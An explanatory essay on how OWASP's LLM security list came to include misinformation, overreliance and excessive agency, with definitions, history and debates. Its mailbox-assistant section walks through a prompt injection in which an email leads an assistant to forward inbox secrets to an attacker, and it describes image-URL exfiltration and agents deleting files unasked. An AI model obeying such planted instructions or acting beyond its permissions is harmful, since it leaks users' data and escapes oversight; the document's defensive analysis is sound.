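# Value-laden categories in LLM security taxonomies: misinformation, overreliance and excessive agency

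## Security taxonomies and what makes a category value-laden

A security taxonomy sorts weaknesses, attacks or risks into categories so that people can plan, test and report by them. Several organisations publish taxonomies for applications that run on large language models (LLMs), the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is among the most widely used. It lists attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone's text steers a model away from what the developer intended. Other entries are not attacks. Excessive agency is OWASP's term for the harm made possible by giving an LLM system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP defines misinformation as false or misleading model output that is credible enough to influence a person, a workflow or an AI agent, whether or not anyone intended it. The 2023 edition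 also had an entry for overreliance, which means acting on a model's output without checking it as carefully as the stakes require.

Misinformation, overreliance and excessive agency can all do damage with no attacker present. A tester has to decide what is true, how much checking is enough, or how much power is too much before reporting that a system has one of these problems. Such categories are value-laden, meaning that nobody can apply them without a standard of what is true, appropriate, harmful or excessive.

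### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, much of it as ranked lists of ten. Its GenAI Security Project maintains the list for LLMs. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026 for developers, architects, security teams and executives who run them. In a release the following month, OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours and a community of over 30,000 members, though it counted LinkedIn members, so the figure measures interest more than work. Compliance staff also use the list. Invicti, a security vendor, reports in its commentary *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that an appendix maps all ten entries to nine other frameworks, so a company can connect them to rules it already follows. A separate OWASP list, the Top 10 for Agentic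 Applications, covers systems in which the model acts through tools.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what adversaries do against or through AI systems. It follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional networks. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, an August 2026 guide by the security vendor Expel. MITRE (2023) recommends the catalogue for assessing threats, reporting attacks and red teaming, in which a company's own testers play the attacker. One ATLAS case study describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that led to losses of over $77 million. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS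 Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, name Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and HCA Healthcare among the recent contributors. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

### Weakness, vulnerability, threat, risk and harm

Security people use five words for things that ordinary speech runs together.

A weakness is a type of mistake. MITRE keeps a public list of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and the *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The standard example is SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and pastes the answer into a database query without properly checking it for characters that have a special meaning in SQL. If the "name" contains a command, the database runs it.

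A vulnerability is an exploitable mistake of this kind in a particular product. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, explains that a type of flaw has a CWE number, while a publicly known flaw in one product gets a CVE number. GCVE's *CWE-89*, a page in a public vulnerability database, links 28,436 vulnerabilities to the single weakness of SQL injection. LLM applications have had such vulnerabilities too. GCVE's *CWE-1427* includes one in certain versions of GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion ticket with restricted access.

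A threat is anything that might turn the flaw into damage. In the GitLab case, the obvious threat is an outsider who wants to read the private tickets. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a threat broadly, as any "circumstance or event" that could do damage through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. An employee who runs the wrong command would also qualify.

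Risk combines how bad the damage would be with how likely it is, as in NIST's *risk* entry. The same GitLab flaw is a small risk to a firm whose private tickets record spelling mistakes and a large one to a firm that uses them to discuss unfixed security holes.

Harm is the damage itself, such as the money a customer loses to a fraudster who found personal details in a leaked ticket. NIST's *harm* entry includes social, physical and financial damage, but NIST wrote it for breaches of personal data, so it is little help with a chatbot's bad advice.

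Definitions of these terms vary, even within NIST. Its *Glossary* gathers wordings from many publications and carries a warning against treating them as "official" or "preferred". The entry for *vulnerability* alone has more than a dozen definitions, one of which reads, in full, "The inability to withstand adversity." MITRE's definition requires a flaw that someone can exploit, whereas several of NIST's include weaknesses that an event may trigger by accident. The choice of definition therefore partly determines whether a harmful failure that no adversary caused can reveal a "vulnerability".

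The OWASP top ten mixes attacks, weaknesses and outcomes in one list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications store text for the model to search), and improper output handling. Poisoning is an attack in which someone tampers with the data from which a model learns. Improper output handling is a weakness in which a model's output is passed to other software without being checked. Sensitive information disclosure and misinformation are outcomes. Prompt injection fits two of these types, since most people use the phrase for an attack, while MITRE's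 *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* treats it as a weakness in how a product builds its prompts. The vocabulary was loose from early on. In the introduction to version 1.1, OWASP (2023) described contributors who proposed "potential vulnerabilities", wrote up "43 distinct threats" and voted them down to ten "vulnerabilities".

This does little harm in a list of priorities, because a busy team mostly wants to know what to worry about, but it does change what testing involves. A tester can look for a weakness by inspecting how the system is built, but has to read and judge the system's output to find an outcome such as misinformation.

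### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security work traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see information. *Appendix B*, a glossary from the US health agency ASPR, repeats NIST's wording, "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys information or systems. Availability means that authorised people can use them when they need to. In a hospital, a clerk who reads a celebrity's file breaches confidentiality, an intruder who changes a recorded dose breaches integrity, and criminals who lock the records system take away availability.

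MITRE's definition of a vulnerability requires a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Excessive agency easily meets this requirement. An LLM assistant with too much access can leak, change or delete files, and OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes impacts across all three properties. Misinformation is harder to fit. A chatbot that invents a drug dose has disclosed no secret, changed no stored record and locked nobody out. Calling the invented dose a failure of integrity would stretch a term that normally concerns tampering with information to cover information that was wrong from the start. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* names security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability as consequences, but only the breaches clearly involve confidentiality, integrity or availability.

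### Three questions for any category

How value-laden a category is comes out fairly well from three questions:

1. Can the failure occur with no attacker?
2. Must someone supply a standard before anyone can apply the category?
3. Would two competent testers with different standards reach different verdicts on the same system?

The absence of an attacker does not by itself make a category value-laden. Disk failure, for example, requires no attacker, yet people agree on when a disk has failed. It still helps to ask whether there is an attacker, because an attacker makes it easier for the tester to identify a violation. When an outsider reads a private ticket, the tester can tell from the access rules who was in the wrong. When a company's own assistant deletes a folder after a vague request from an authorized employee, the tester has to find some other rule that was broken, and there may not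 be one.

Few categories need no standard at all, since even confidentiality depends on a decision about who may see what. Categories differ in how much of the standard someone has to add, and in whether the developer wrote it down before the test began. The question about disagreement probably separates the categories best, and a company could try it out by giving the same system to two testers and comparing their reports.

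| Category | Can it occur with no attacker? | What standard must someone supply? | Would competent testers disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Occasionally, as when an apostrophe in a surname breaks a query | Very little: input should not run as a command | Rarely |
| Prompt injection | Yes, on the 2026 wording | What the developer intended the model to do | Seldom over a data leak, more often over a change of tone or topic |
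| Excessive agency | Yes | What the task needs, and which actions call for approval | Seldom over unused permissions, often over autonomy |
| Overreliance | Yes, typically | How much checking the stakes call for | Often |
| Misinformation | Yes | Which sources count as authoritative, and what makes an answer misleading | Seldom over an invented fact, often over a contested or incomplete answer |

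Security categories differ in how much they depend on a system's intended use, and even SQL injection depends on it slightly. Running SQL commands that a user types is a serious flaw in a shop's search box, but it is what a database administration tool is meant to do. Prompt injection has come to depend more on the developer's intent as its definition has changed. In 2023, OWASP's full description required an attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 version also covers a legitimate user whose input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. A tester who applies that version needs to know what the developer intended, and developers do not always write it down.

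Excessive agency alone includes cases that require very different amounts of value judgment. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool meant only to read from a database, which connects through an account that can also change and delete records. The tester compares the tool's purpose with the account's permissions, and two testers should agree. Another example, listed under failure to verify "high-impact actions", is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. Most people would count deletion as high-impact, but they might well disagree about sending routine emails or moving meetings.

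The 2023 summary of overreliance describes people or systems "overly depending" on LLMs and refers to "inappropriate" content, which leaves readers to judge how much dependence is too much and what content is inappropriate. The failure also depends partly on how people use the software. The same summarising tool may be safe in an office where a lawyer checks every citation and dangerous in one where nobody does, so a tester cannot determine whether it is safe by examining the tool alone.

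Identifying misinformation takes more judgment in some cases than in others. If a model cites a court case that does not exist, a search of the court records should show that the citation is false. But the 2026 definition that Infosecurity Magazine reports also covers "incomplete" and "misleading" information, which takes more than checking records to identify. Two doctors could read the same accurate summary of a disputed treatment and disagree about whether it left out something essential.

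Security taxonomies had value-laden categories before LLM taxonomies made them more prominent. MITRE's glossary reserves the word "insufficient" for properties that vary on a sliding scale with context and tolerance for risk. For example, generating a cryptographic key needs far more randomness than picking a greeting message. By contrast, the glossary treats a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, as "always incorrect". It also discourages the term "business logic", which people use for flaws that nobody can recognise without knowing the business's rules. If a shop lets customers combine two discounts, for instance, that may be a bug or a deliberate policy.

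Critics object that entries such as misinformation and excessive agency put contested norms into documents that companies use as checklists. Whoever writes the test decides what counts as true or excessive, so a pass or fail can look like a technical finding when it depends on that person's choice.

The defence of these entries is that anyone who runs these systems needs them, because once a model's output can trigger other software, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" (2026 edition, quoted by Invicti). The deployer, the organisation that puts the application into use and answers for it, has to decide how far to trust the model anyway, and a named entry gives it a reason to decide before something goes wrong.

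## How the categories entered the OWASP list

In the spring of 2023 there was plenty of research on AI security but very little organised work on LLMs. Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security, collected the papers and blog posts he could find and used ChatGPT to summarise them. He then gave ChatGPT a few examples from OWASP's top ten for web applications and asked it to draft a similar list for LLMs. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, Contrast's chief technology officer, who had written the first OWASP Top 10 in 2001, without mentioning that ChatGPT had produced most of it. Williams encouraged him, and Wilson became the leader of a new OWASP project. Wilson tells this story in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security.

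### The first public draft

OWASP released a draft of the list in May 2023, according to the security vendor Trend Micro. ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* gives the draft's ten entries in order: prompt injections, data leakage, inadequate sandboxing (poor isolation of the model from other systems), unauthorised code execution, server-side request forgery (getting a server to send requests it should not), overreliance on LLM-generated content, inadequate AI alignment, insufficient access controls, improper error handling, and training data poisoning.

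Several of these entries, though not overreliance or alignment, would fit on a list for ordinary web applications, as one would expect if the draft grew out of ChatGPT's imitation of such a list. Those two entries may also have come from ChatGPT, but this is a guess, because it is unclear how much anyone edited its text before the public draft.

The original text on overreliance was mostly about people. CSO Online, reporting on the draft, quotes OWASP's warning that organisations and users "may trust LLM-generated content without verification". OWASP's example was a company that uses an LLM to write its security reports and then bases critical decisions on one that contains wrong data. Rik Turner of the research firm Omdia told CSO Online that an analyst can easily reject an answer that is obviously wrong. He worried more about a plausible wrong answer, which might lead the analyst to take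 down a system or lock a wealthy customer out of an account for hours.

At least one reader found overreliance an unusual entry in the draft OWASP list. Chris Hughes, co-founder of the security firm Aquia, told ReversingLabs that it "isn't necessarily a direct technical vulnerability like some of the others". He still thought it one of the most pertinent risks in the draft, because it drew attention to how people and software affect each other. He also worried that developers who leaned on LLMs would lose their skills. Lost skill is a real harm, but it has little to do with confidentiality, integrity or availability, which suggests how broadly the entry could be interpreted.

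OWASP later dropped its draft entry on inadequate AI alignment from the list. According to CSO Online, the entry covered cases where an LLM's objectives and behaviour do not match its intended use, leading to undesired consequences or vulnerabilities. This is narrower than the usual meaning of alignment in AI research, which is getting a system to pursue what people actually want from it. OWASP attributed the problem to poorly defined objectives, too little testing, and training data or reward functions (the scoring rules that steer a model during training) that encouraged the wrong behaviour. Its example was an assistant for system administrators that runs harmful commands or favours actions that make the system slower or less secure. OWASP advised developers to define the intended behaviour at the design stage, align the reward functions and training data with it, and test the model across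 many situations.

The entry named the intended use as its standard and left the developer to define it. The remedies were less suited to OWASP's main audience, people who build applications, because a team that rents its model from a company such as OpenAI has little say over the reward function. Such a team could write down what it wanted and test for it, but it could not retrain the model when a test failed.

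### Excessive agency appears

Version 0.5 of the OWASP list, dated 1 July 2023, has no alignment entry. It ranks excessive agency eighth and overreliance ninth (OWASP, 2023).

OWASP's written account does not establish that excessive agency replaced alignment, although the two overlap, since a harmful command from the administrators' assistant could come under either. In its announcement, OWASP (2023) called the earlier draft a "straw man" and explained that the group had kept and improved half of its entries, while the rest were brand new. OWASP did not match particular new entries to old ones in that text.

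Four names appear in both lists with little or no change: prompt injection, data leakage, training data poisoning and overreliance. If "half" is exact, a fifth entry was kept under another name, most likely insufficient access controls, which resembles the new entry for permission issues.

Excessive agency also resembles the first draft's entry on inadequate sandboxing more closely than its entry on alignment. The sandboxing entry advised restricting the model's access to sensitive resources and limiting its capabilities to the minimum that its purpose required. Version 0.5 gives nearly the same advice for excessive agency, and its text on data poisoning refers readers to the sandboxing entry, which no longer existed. If excessive agency grew out of an earlier entry, sandboxing seems at least as likely a source as alignment, and both may have contributed.

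The new entry offered a remedy that application developers could apply themselves, since they can usually limit what a model can affect even when they cannot change how it behaves. Version 0.5 places the controls in the systems the model acts on, regardless of whether the misbehaviour comes from an attack, a badly written prompt or a hallucination (false output that the model presents as fact).

### A charter for "security and safety"

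In his introduction to version 0.5, Wilson wrote that his working group's purpose was to identify the top "security and safety issues" that developers and security teams must consider. The inclusion of safety helps to explain why failures that hurt users could be on the list even when there was no attacker. If the charter had covered only security, someone would probably have had to justify including overreliance.

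However, the draft did not distinguish between the two words. It describes its contents as "important vulnerability types" and calls overreliance "a security vulnerability". Yet one of its examples of overreliance is an LLM that writes a poem or story that makes no logical sense, which might annoy a reader but does not clearly breach security.

OWASP has since described the scope in different ways. In the project's code repository, it presents the list as a "broad consensus" on the most critical security risks and limits the project to the security of LLM applications. The current charter of OWASP's wider GenAI Security Project covers "security and safety risks". In a July 2024 newsletter, OWASP (2024) came closer to defining safety when it said the next edition would address the operator's security, the user's safety, and the user's trust in the application. The last category easily includes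 false answers that customers believe.

The people who interpreted this charter came largely from the security industry. The contributor page of version 0.5 lists employees of security firms such as Trellix, Snyk and HackerOne and of technology companies such as Google, AWS and IBM, with a few people from universities. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New reference standard on LLM application security started*, urged alignment researchers to take part, both to offer their expertise and to learn from the security community's long experience of writing standards. The post drew no comments, though some alignment researchers may have joined anyway.

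### Choosing ten from 43

Wilson had thought ten or fifteen people in the world might be interested, but 260 had signed up by the time he spoke to ReversingLabs. The group had given itself eight weeks to produce a first version because software teams had so little guidance. He expected reaching consensus among more than 200 experts from many disciplines to be one of the biggest difficulties. The group had over 370 members by version 0.5, over 440 by version 0.9, and nearly 500 by version 1.1.

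A month of brainstorming produced 43 threats, which members cut to ten over several rounds of voting, according to OWASP's introduction to version 1.1. Sub-teams then examined each surviving entry and put it out for public review. A little over 125 of the nearly 500 experts were active contributors.

These figures measure the size of the group better than the agreement within it. The introduction gives no turnout or vote totals, so it does not show whether overreliance won its place easily or narrowly. It also describes no test that a proposal had to pass to count as a security matter. The members chose what they considered most critical, which is a sensible way to set priorities, but a vote on importance does not separate security problems from other problems that are critical to a business.

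The voters also relied mainly on expert judgement. Wilson told ReversingLabs that he expected later editions to use more data from real breaches and vulnerabilities, as other OWASP lists already did.

Most of the rewriting happened between version 0.5 and the release candidate. In version 0.9, OWASP (2023) reported that sub-teams of at least 12 experts had examined every entry. The group also merged two entries from version 0.5 and added one that had narrowly missed inclusion earlier. Judging by the two lists, it merged permission issues and insecure plugins into insecure plugin design, and added model theft.

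Excessive agency and overreliance kept their places, but their definitions changed. The definition of excessive agency now included functionality, permissions and autonomy, as it still does. The summary of overreliance now covered "systems or people" that depend too much on LLMs, which explicitly brought users' habits into a list for software developers. The full description in version 0.5 had mentioned only systems.

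Version 1.0 followed in early August 2023. Paganini's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM* reproduced the overreliance summary unchanged from version 0.9. Version 1.1, published that October, kept the same ten entries and added a diagram of how data flows through a typical application.

By then the project had also tried to distinguish overreliance from insecure output handling, the technical category closest to it. In version 1.1, OWASP explains that insecure output handling concerns output before the application passes it to other components, while overreliance covers "broader concerns around overdependence" on the accuracy and appropriateness of what the model produces. The distinction is clear enough when an application runs whatever code its model writes. Failing to check the code for dangerous commands before running it is insecure output handling, while a programmer who accepts the code because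 the model usually gets such things right is showing overreliance.

### The argument over overreliance

Preparations for the next edition began with a survey, which drew more than 100 responses. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, Wilson told Mello he was surprised that security people wanted more advice on safety and bias. Application security teams had not dealt with such things before, he said, "but they're getting asked to help with them". This is probably the best evidence for why categories of this kind kept their support. Security staff wanted guidance on the problems their companies had started giving them, whether or not these were strictly security problems.

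Wilson also told Mello why data was slow to replace opinion. The team had found that public descriptions of known vulnerabilities did not suit the risks of LLMs. An application is either open to SQL injection or not, but with an LLM, he said, the questions become how vulnerable the application is and to what.

The clearest public record of disagreement is a June 2024 newsletter in which OWASP (2024) presented 34 candidates for the new edition and asked members to vote by the end of the month. One group of candidates was headed "Alignment, Safety & Trust". Alignment, which had dropped off the list a year earlier, returned as a candidate called "Alignment & Value Mismatch". It covered responses that violate an organisation's policies and values, and its examples included hate speech, bias and misinformation. This made the deployer's own values the standard more openly than anything in the 2023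 editions. Another candidate, "Dangerous Hallucinations", covered plausible but false information that a model presents with confidence.

A proposal in the same group was to rewrite the overreliance entry, whose summary said that overreliance could lead to misinformation because of hallucinations. The reason given was that neither overreliance nor hallucination causes the other, and that hallucination should have its own entry. This is a good objection, since a reader may disbelieve a court case that the model invented, or blindly trust an answer that happens to be right. The 2023 entry combined a fault in the output with a fault in how someone uses it. A company may well have to deal with both, but it will look for them in different places and fix them in different ways.

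The proposal assumed that both problems belonged on the list. In May 2024, OWASP's issue tracker for the project had one recent open issue about overreliance, which suggested adding a human in the loop to the advice on prevention. The others dealt with dead links, numbering, diagrams, translations and additions to various entries. Judging by the titles, nobody seems to have questioned in these issues whether overreliance or excessive agency should be on the list. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the group held much of its discussion on Slack, and objections raised there would not appear in the tracker.

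Members had less reason to question whether excessive agency belonged on the list, because it applied to a growing class of products. When OWASP reported the results of the vote in July 2024, it noted that agents, the systems that act through tools, were rising in importance and "inherently relate to the existing entry on excessive agency". Two of the candidates concerned agents directly.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

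OWASP planned to publish the new edition on 1 October 2024 and announced it in November, as the 2025 list. The method again combined brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners, as Wilson described in the announcement (OWASP, 2024). Misinformation replaced Overreliance at number nine, and the new entry treats overreliance as a related problem that makes misinformation worse. The change gave false output its own heading, which is close to what the June proposal had asked for, though OWASP has not said that the proposal was the reason. Alignment and value mismatch did not become an entry.

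Sandy Dunn, a chief information security officer who worked on the list, described the other changes in *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, an ITSPmagazine podcast interview. Insecure plugin design was merged into supply chain risks and model theft into unbounded consumption, which made room for two new entries, system prompt leakage and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. Some members wanted a longer list, but Dunn argued strongly for ten because people can take in that many: "as soon as you give me 20, I want to hide under my desk". With only ten places, keeping misinformation meant leaving out some more conventional security problem.

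Dunn called the process "very democratic", with votes, polls and an effort to resolve disagreements. Dunn also praised Wilson for keeping the group productive and out of theoretical arguments about where something should go. That was an achievement with hundreds of volunteers, but avoiding those arguments may also partly explain why so little debate about the list's scope is on record.

The 2025 edition moved misinformation from a category's description into its title. The category, previously called Overreliance, had been on the list since the first public draft, and its 2023 summary already named misinformation as a consequence. Rock Lambros, a security consultant who joined the work on the 2025 edition near its end, was therefore only partly right when he told ITSPmagazine that the original list had dealt with foundational, technical risks, and that misinformation marked a shift because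 people now depended on LLMs for communication and decisions.

Later in the interview, when the host brought up AI's effects on society, Lambros admitted to having "never, ever, ever" introduced a security control with its social effect in mind, since such controls mostly face inward. Many security officers would probably say the same. But false output from a public chatbot reaches customers and readers, so whoever writes the controls for misinformation has to think about people outside the company.

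The 2026 edition kept the names "excessive agency" and "misinformation". OWASP drew on records of thousands of incidents as well as practitioners' opinions, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third and misinformation from ninth to seventh.

| Edition | Entry | Rank | Definition in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public draft, May 2023 | Overreliance on LLM-generated content | 6 | People or organisations trust a model's output without verifying it |
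| First public draft, May 2023 | Inadequate AI alignment | 7 | The model's objectives and behaviour do not match its intended use |
| Version 0.5, July 2023 | Excessive agency | 8 | A model with unrestricted power to act on other systems takes undesirable actions |
| Version 0.5, July 2023 | Overreliance | 9 | Systems depend too heavily on LLMs without adequate oversight |
| Versions 1.0 and 1.1, August and October 2023 | Excessive agency | 8 | Too much functionality, permission or autonomy leads to unintended consequences |
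| Versions 1.0 and 1.1, August and October 2023 | Overreliance | 9 | Systems or people depend too heavily on LLMs without oversight |
| 2025, published November 2024 | Excessive agency | 6 | Unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output can set off damaging actions |
| 2025, published November 2024 | Misinformation | 9 | The model produces false or misleading information that looks credible |
| 2026, published August 2026 | Excessive agency | 3 | As in 2025 |
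| 2026, published August 2026 | Misinformation | 7 | Wrong, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output is credible enough to influence a person, workflow or agent |

The change from overreliance to misinformation made part of a tester's job easier, because a tester can compare a model's answers with a reliable source without knowing how carefully users will check them.

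## Excessive agency as a check on functions, permissions and autonomy

To check for excessive agency, a tester compares what a system can do with what its task requires. OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, alone or in combination, and its 2025 text gives examples of each. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition names the same causes and recommends giving models fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions.

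### The three components

A tool has excessive functionality when it can do more than the task requires. OWASP describes a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. Another example is a tool the developers tried out, replaced with a better one and forgot to remove. OWASP recommends giving the model as few tools as possible, each with as few functions as possible, and avoiding open-ended tools. For example, an application that has to save its output to a file could use a tool that runs any command on the computer, but a tool that only writes files could do much less damage.

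Permissions concern what other systems let the tool do. An assistant that recommends products may need to read the product table in a shop's database, but it doesn't need to read other tables or change any records. OWASP wants the database to enforce that limit through the account that the tool uses to log in. If a tool fetches one employee's files through an account that can open everyone's files, a single mistake may expose them all. The tool should instead act with that employee's permissions, and only the ones it needs.

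A tool without a delete function cannot send a deletion request. If it has the function but lacks permission to delete, the database rejects the request. A careful developer removes both the function and the permission, because either safeguard may have a flaw.

A system has excessive autonomy when it takes high-impact actions that nobody has checked. OWASP recommends requiring a person to approve such actions first. For example, an application that writes social media posts for a user should get the user's approval before publishing one.

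OWASP also wants the receiving system to check every request against security policy, so that the model never makes the final decision on whether an action is allowed. This is sensible, since a model that an attacker has misled may well be wrong about its own permissions too. OWASP says logging and rate limits (caps on how many actions a system can take in a given time) reduce the damage but don't prevent the problem.

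### The mailbox assistant

OWASP's worked example is a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. The attack has five steps:

1. The developer picks a ready-made email tool that can read messages. It can also send them.
2. The user connects the assistant to a mailbox, with a login that allows both.
3. An attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for the model.
4. The assistant reads the email in order to summarise it, and the model follows the attacker's instructions.
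5. The assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker.

OWASP gives one remedy for each component. If the tool can only read mail, the model may still follow the attacker's instructions, but it has no send function to call. If the tool has a read-only login through OAuth, a standard way for users to give an application limited access to an account, it can try to send the message, but the email service rejects the request. If human approval is required, no email is sent until the user has reviewed the draft and pressed "send".

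Any of these would have stopped the theft. The read-only tool and the read-only login work even when the user is not paying attention. Approval would probably work here too, but mainly because a summarising assistant has no reason to send anything, so a draft addressed to a stranger would look odd. A user who had to approve forty routine messages a day would probably stop reading them carefully.

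The remedies do not prevent the prompt injection itself. An attacker could still corrupt the summary, for instance by getting the model to leave out a warning from the user's bank. Information might also leak without a send function. Under prompt injection, version 1.1 of the list describes a web page with instructions that lead a model to add an image to its answer. The image's web address contains a summary of the user's conversation, so the user's browser discloses the summary when it loads the image (OWASP calls this exfiltration). A mailbox assistant that displayed images could leak email in the same way, and a tester who examined only the email tool would miss it.

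In the 2023 version of the example, the attacker used the mailbox to send spam. OWASP suggested rate limiting as a fallback in both 2023 and 2025, but it helps less against theft than against spam. A cap on outgoing messages stops a spam campaign that needs thousands of them, but a thief may need only one to steal a password.

### What a task description can settle

The mailbox case is easy to judge because the task is narrow, and summarising email does not require sending it. A tester with the task description, a list of the tool's functions and the login's permissions could find the first two faults without running the model. The same goes for a forgotten tool, or an account with write access that the system uses only for reading.

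However, these verdicts depend on how the developer describes the task. If the developer describes the assistant as one that "helps users manage their email", sending, forwarding and deleting all become arguably necessary, and the same tool passes. A company could therefore pass the test by describing the task more broadly. Writing the description before choosing the tools would help.

Autonomy is harder to judge, even with a good description. Beyond a few examples, such as deleting documents, the entry gives no general test of what counts as "high-impact". For an email assistant, the questions might come out like this:

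| Question | Does the task description settle it? |
|---|---|
| Can the assistant send email when its job is to summarise? | Yes |
| Does its login cover colleagues' mailboxes? | Yes, if it serves one user |
| Should it ask before archiving a message? | No, it depends on how easily the user would notice and recover the message |
| Should it ask before accepting a meeting? | No, it depends on what a wrong acceptance would cost |
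| How long may an urgent reply wait for approval? | No, it depends on whether a late reply is worse than a wrong one |

The 2023 edition told developers to have a human approve "all actions", although its description of the problem mentioned only "high-impact actions". The 2025 edition required approval only for high-impact actions. The 2023 rule was easy to test, because any action taken without approval was a failure, but it would have made most agents nearly useless, since someone would have had to approve every search and every opened file. The 2025 rule is more practical, but the deployer has to decide which actions count as high-impact.

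Requiring approval can also do harm by causing delay. Suppose a bank uses an agent to freeze accounts that show signs of fraud. Freezing the wrong account could leave a customer unable to pay the rent, so the action seems high-impact. But if the agent has to wait two hours for approval, a thief may empty the account first. The bank might let the agent freeze accounts immediately and have an employee review each case within the hour. Whether that gives the agent too much autonomy depends on how the bank weighs false alarms against thefts, which a tester can't determine by technical means.

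### Harang's proposal to rename the entry

Rich Harang, in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (2025), suggested calling the entry "Failure to Implement Least Privilege". Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task requires. Harang, who works in LLM security and contributed to the previous edition, approved of the entry's mitigations and wanted only a better title. (He also doubted that misinformation belonged on a security list.)

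The new name has several advantages. It identifies a mistake by the developer, while "excessive agency" could sound like a fault in the model. Security staff already know how to check for least privilege, and most of OWASP's advice is to apply it. Google's guidance for app developers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, interprets the entry in much the same way and recommends least privilege for every tool and function the model can reach. The name would also make the category look less value-laden, because whether a summarising tool needs to send email has a fairly clear answer, while people can argue at length about how much agency is excessive.

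The name would leave out autonomy. An assistant whose job is to delete old files needs a delete function and permission to use it, so a tester who looked only for unnecessary access would find nothing wrong. The assistant could still delete the wrong folder before anyone had a chance to object.

Harang could reply that acting without approval is a privilege, which an agent should have only if its task requires it. His post gives this reading some support, because one mitigation he praises is checking a tool's actions against security policy, and a policy can require approval. This reading would justify the name, but someone would still have to decide whether the task requires unsupervised deletion, which raises the question about high-impact actions again. Many readers would also miss this meaning, since they normally think of privilege as access.

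The existing name seems better for a list that covers agents, although Harang's would be a better title for a checklist of functions and permissions. Wilson's comment on the 2026 edition also supports the existing name. He called for enforceable controls on what AI systems can "access, decide and do" (OWASP), and least privilege in its usual sense has little to do with what a system decides.

### The objection from self-repair

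Larry Maccherone, founder and chief technology officer of Lumenize, objects to the advice itself. He told ReversingLabs that he was sceptical of the entry's rise to third place, because a system can repair itself only if it has enough agency to do so. He proposes "more agency — pointed at the right thing", with people setting the general direction and the AI finding and fixing the faults. He argues that a company that cuts the system's agency in the name of safety loses protection as well as capability, because the system becomes worse at closing its own security gaps.

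Maccherone also doubts that anyone can make an agent secure by inspecting it. People can review traditional software before release because it is fixed, but an agent generates new behaviour each time it runs. He agrees in principle with OWASP's advice to contain the damage, but he expects companies to respond by adding approval steps and policy checks. He would rather they built systems that detect a failure quickly, find its cause and adapt.

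In the same article, Dave Hayes, vice president of product at the identity software company FusionAuth, answers much of this by pointing out that permissions can be deterministic even when the model's behaviour is not. If an agent's credential opens only one customer's record, the agent cannot use it to read the others, whatever text the model produces. The developer can set that limit without predicting the agent's behaviour. Hayes would also make credentials short-lived and easy to revoke.

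These limits deal with the unpredictability of agents better than with repair, because an agent that repairs software has to be able to change something. But least privilege depends on the task, so the access an agent needs for a repair is not excessive when repair is its task. A developer could let the agent write and test a fix in a separate copy of the program, and have a person or an independent check decide whether to release it. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database software company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that verification has to happen outside the model for any agent that touches live systems.

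Such a check takes time, and delay could be harmful during an attack, so Maccherone's worry is partly justified. It is weakest as a reason to let an agent change its own permissions, because an agent that can widen its access to make a repair can also widen it when an attacker tells it to. ReversingLabs quotes no example of a self-repairing system that became safer because it had broad powers, so Maccherone's claim about security remains a prediction.

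### The model as component and as actor

The 2026 edition separates two roles for a model. Invicti explains that the OWASP LLM list covers a model working as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model working as an actor, with tools, memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to affect other systems. OWASP presents the lists as complementary, and its excessive agency entry refers readers to the agentic list for models that are actors.

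Cases of excessive agency can fall on either side of the boundary between the two lists. A model with no tools can hardly have excessive agency, so almost every case involves something that the agentic list mentions. But the mailbox assistant, although it calls a tool, does one small job and may remember nothing afterwards. A company would do better to use both lists for such a system than to spend time deciding which one applies.

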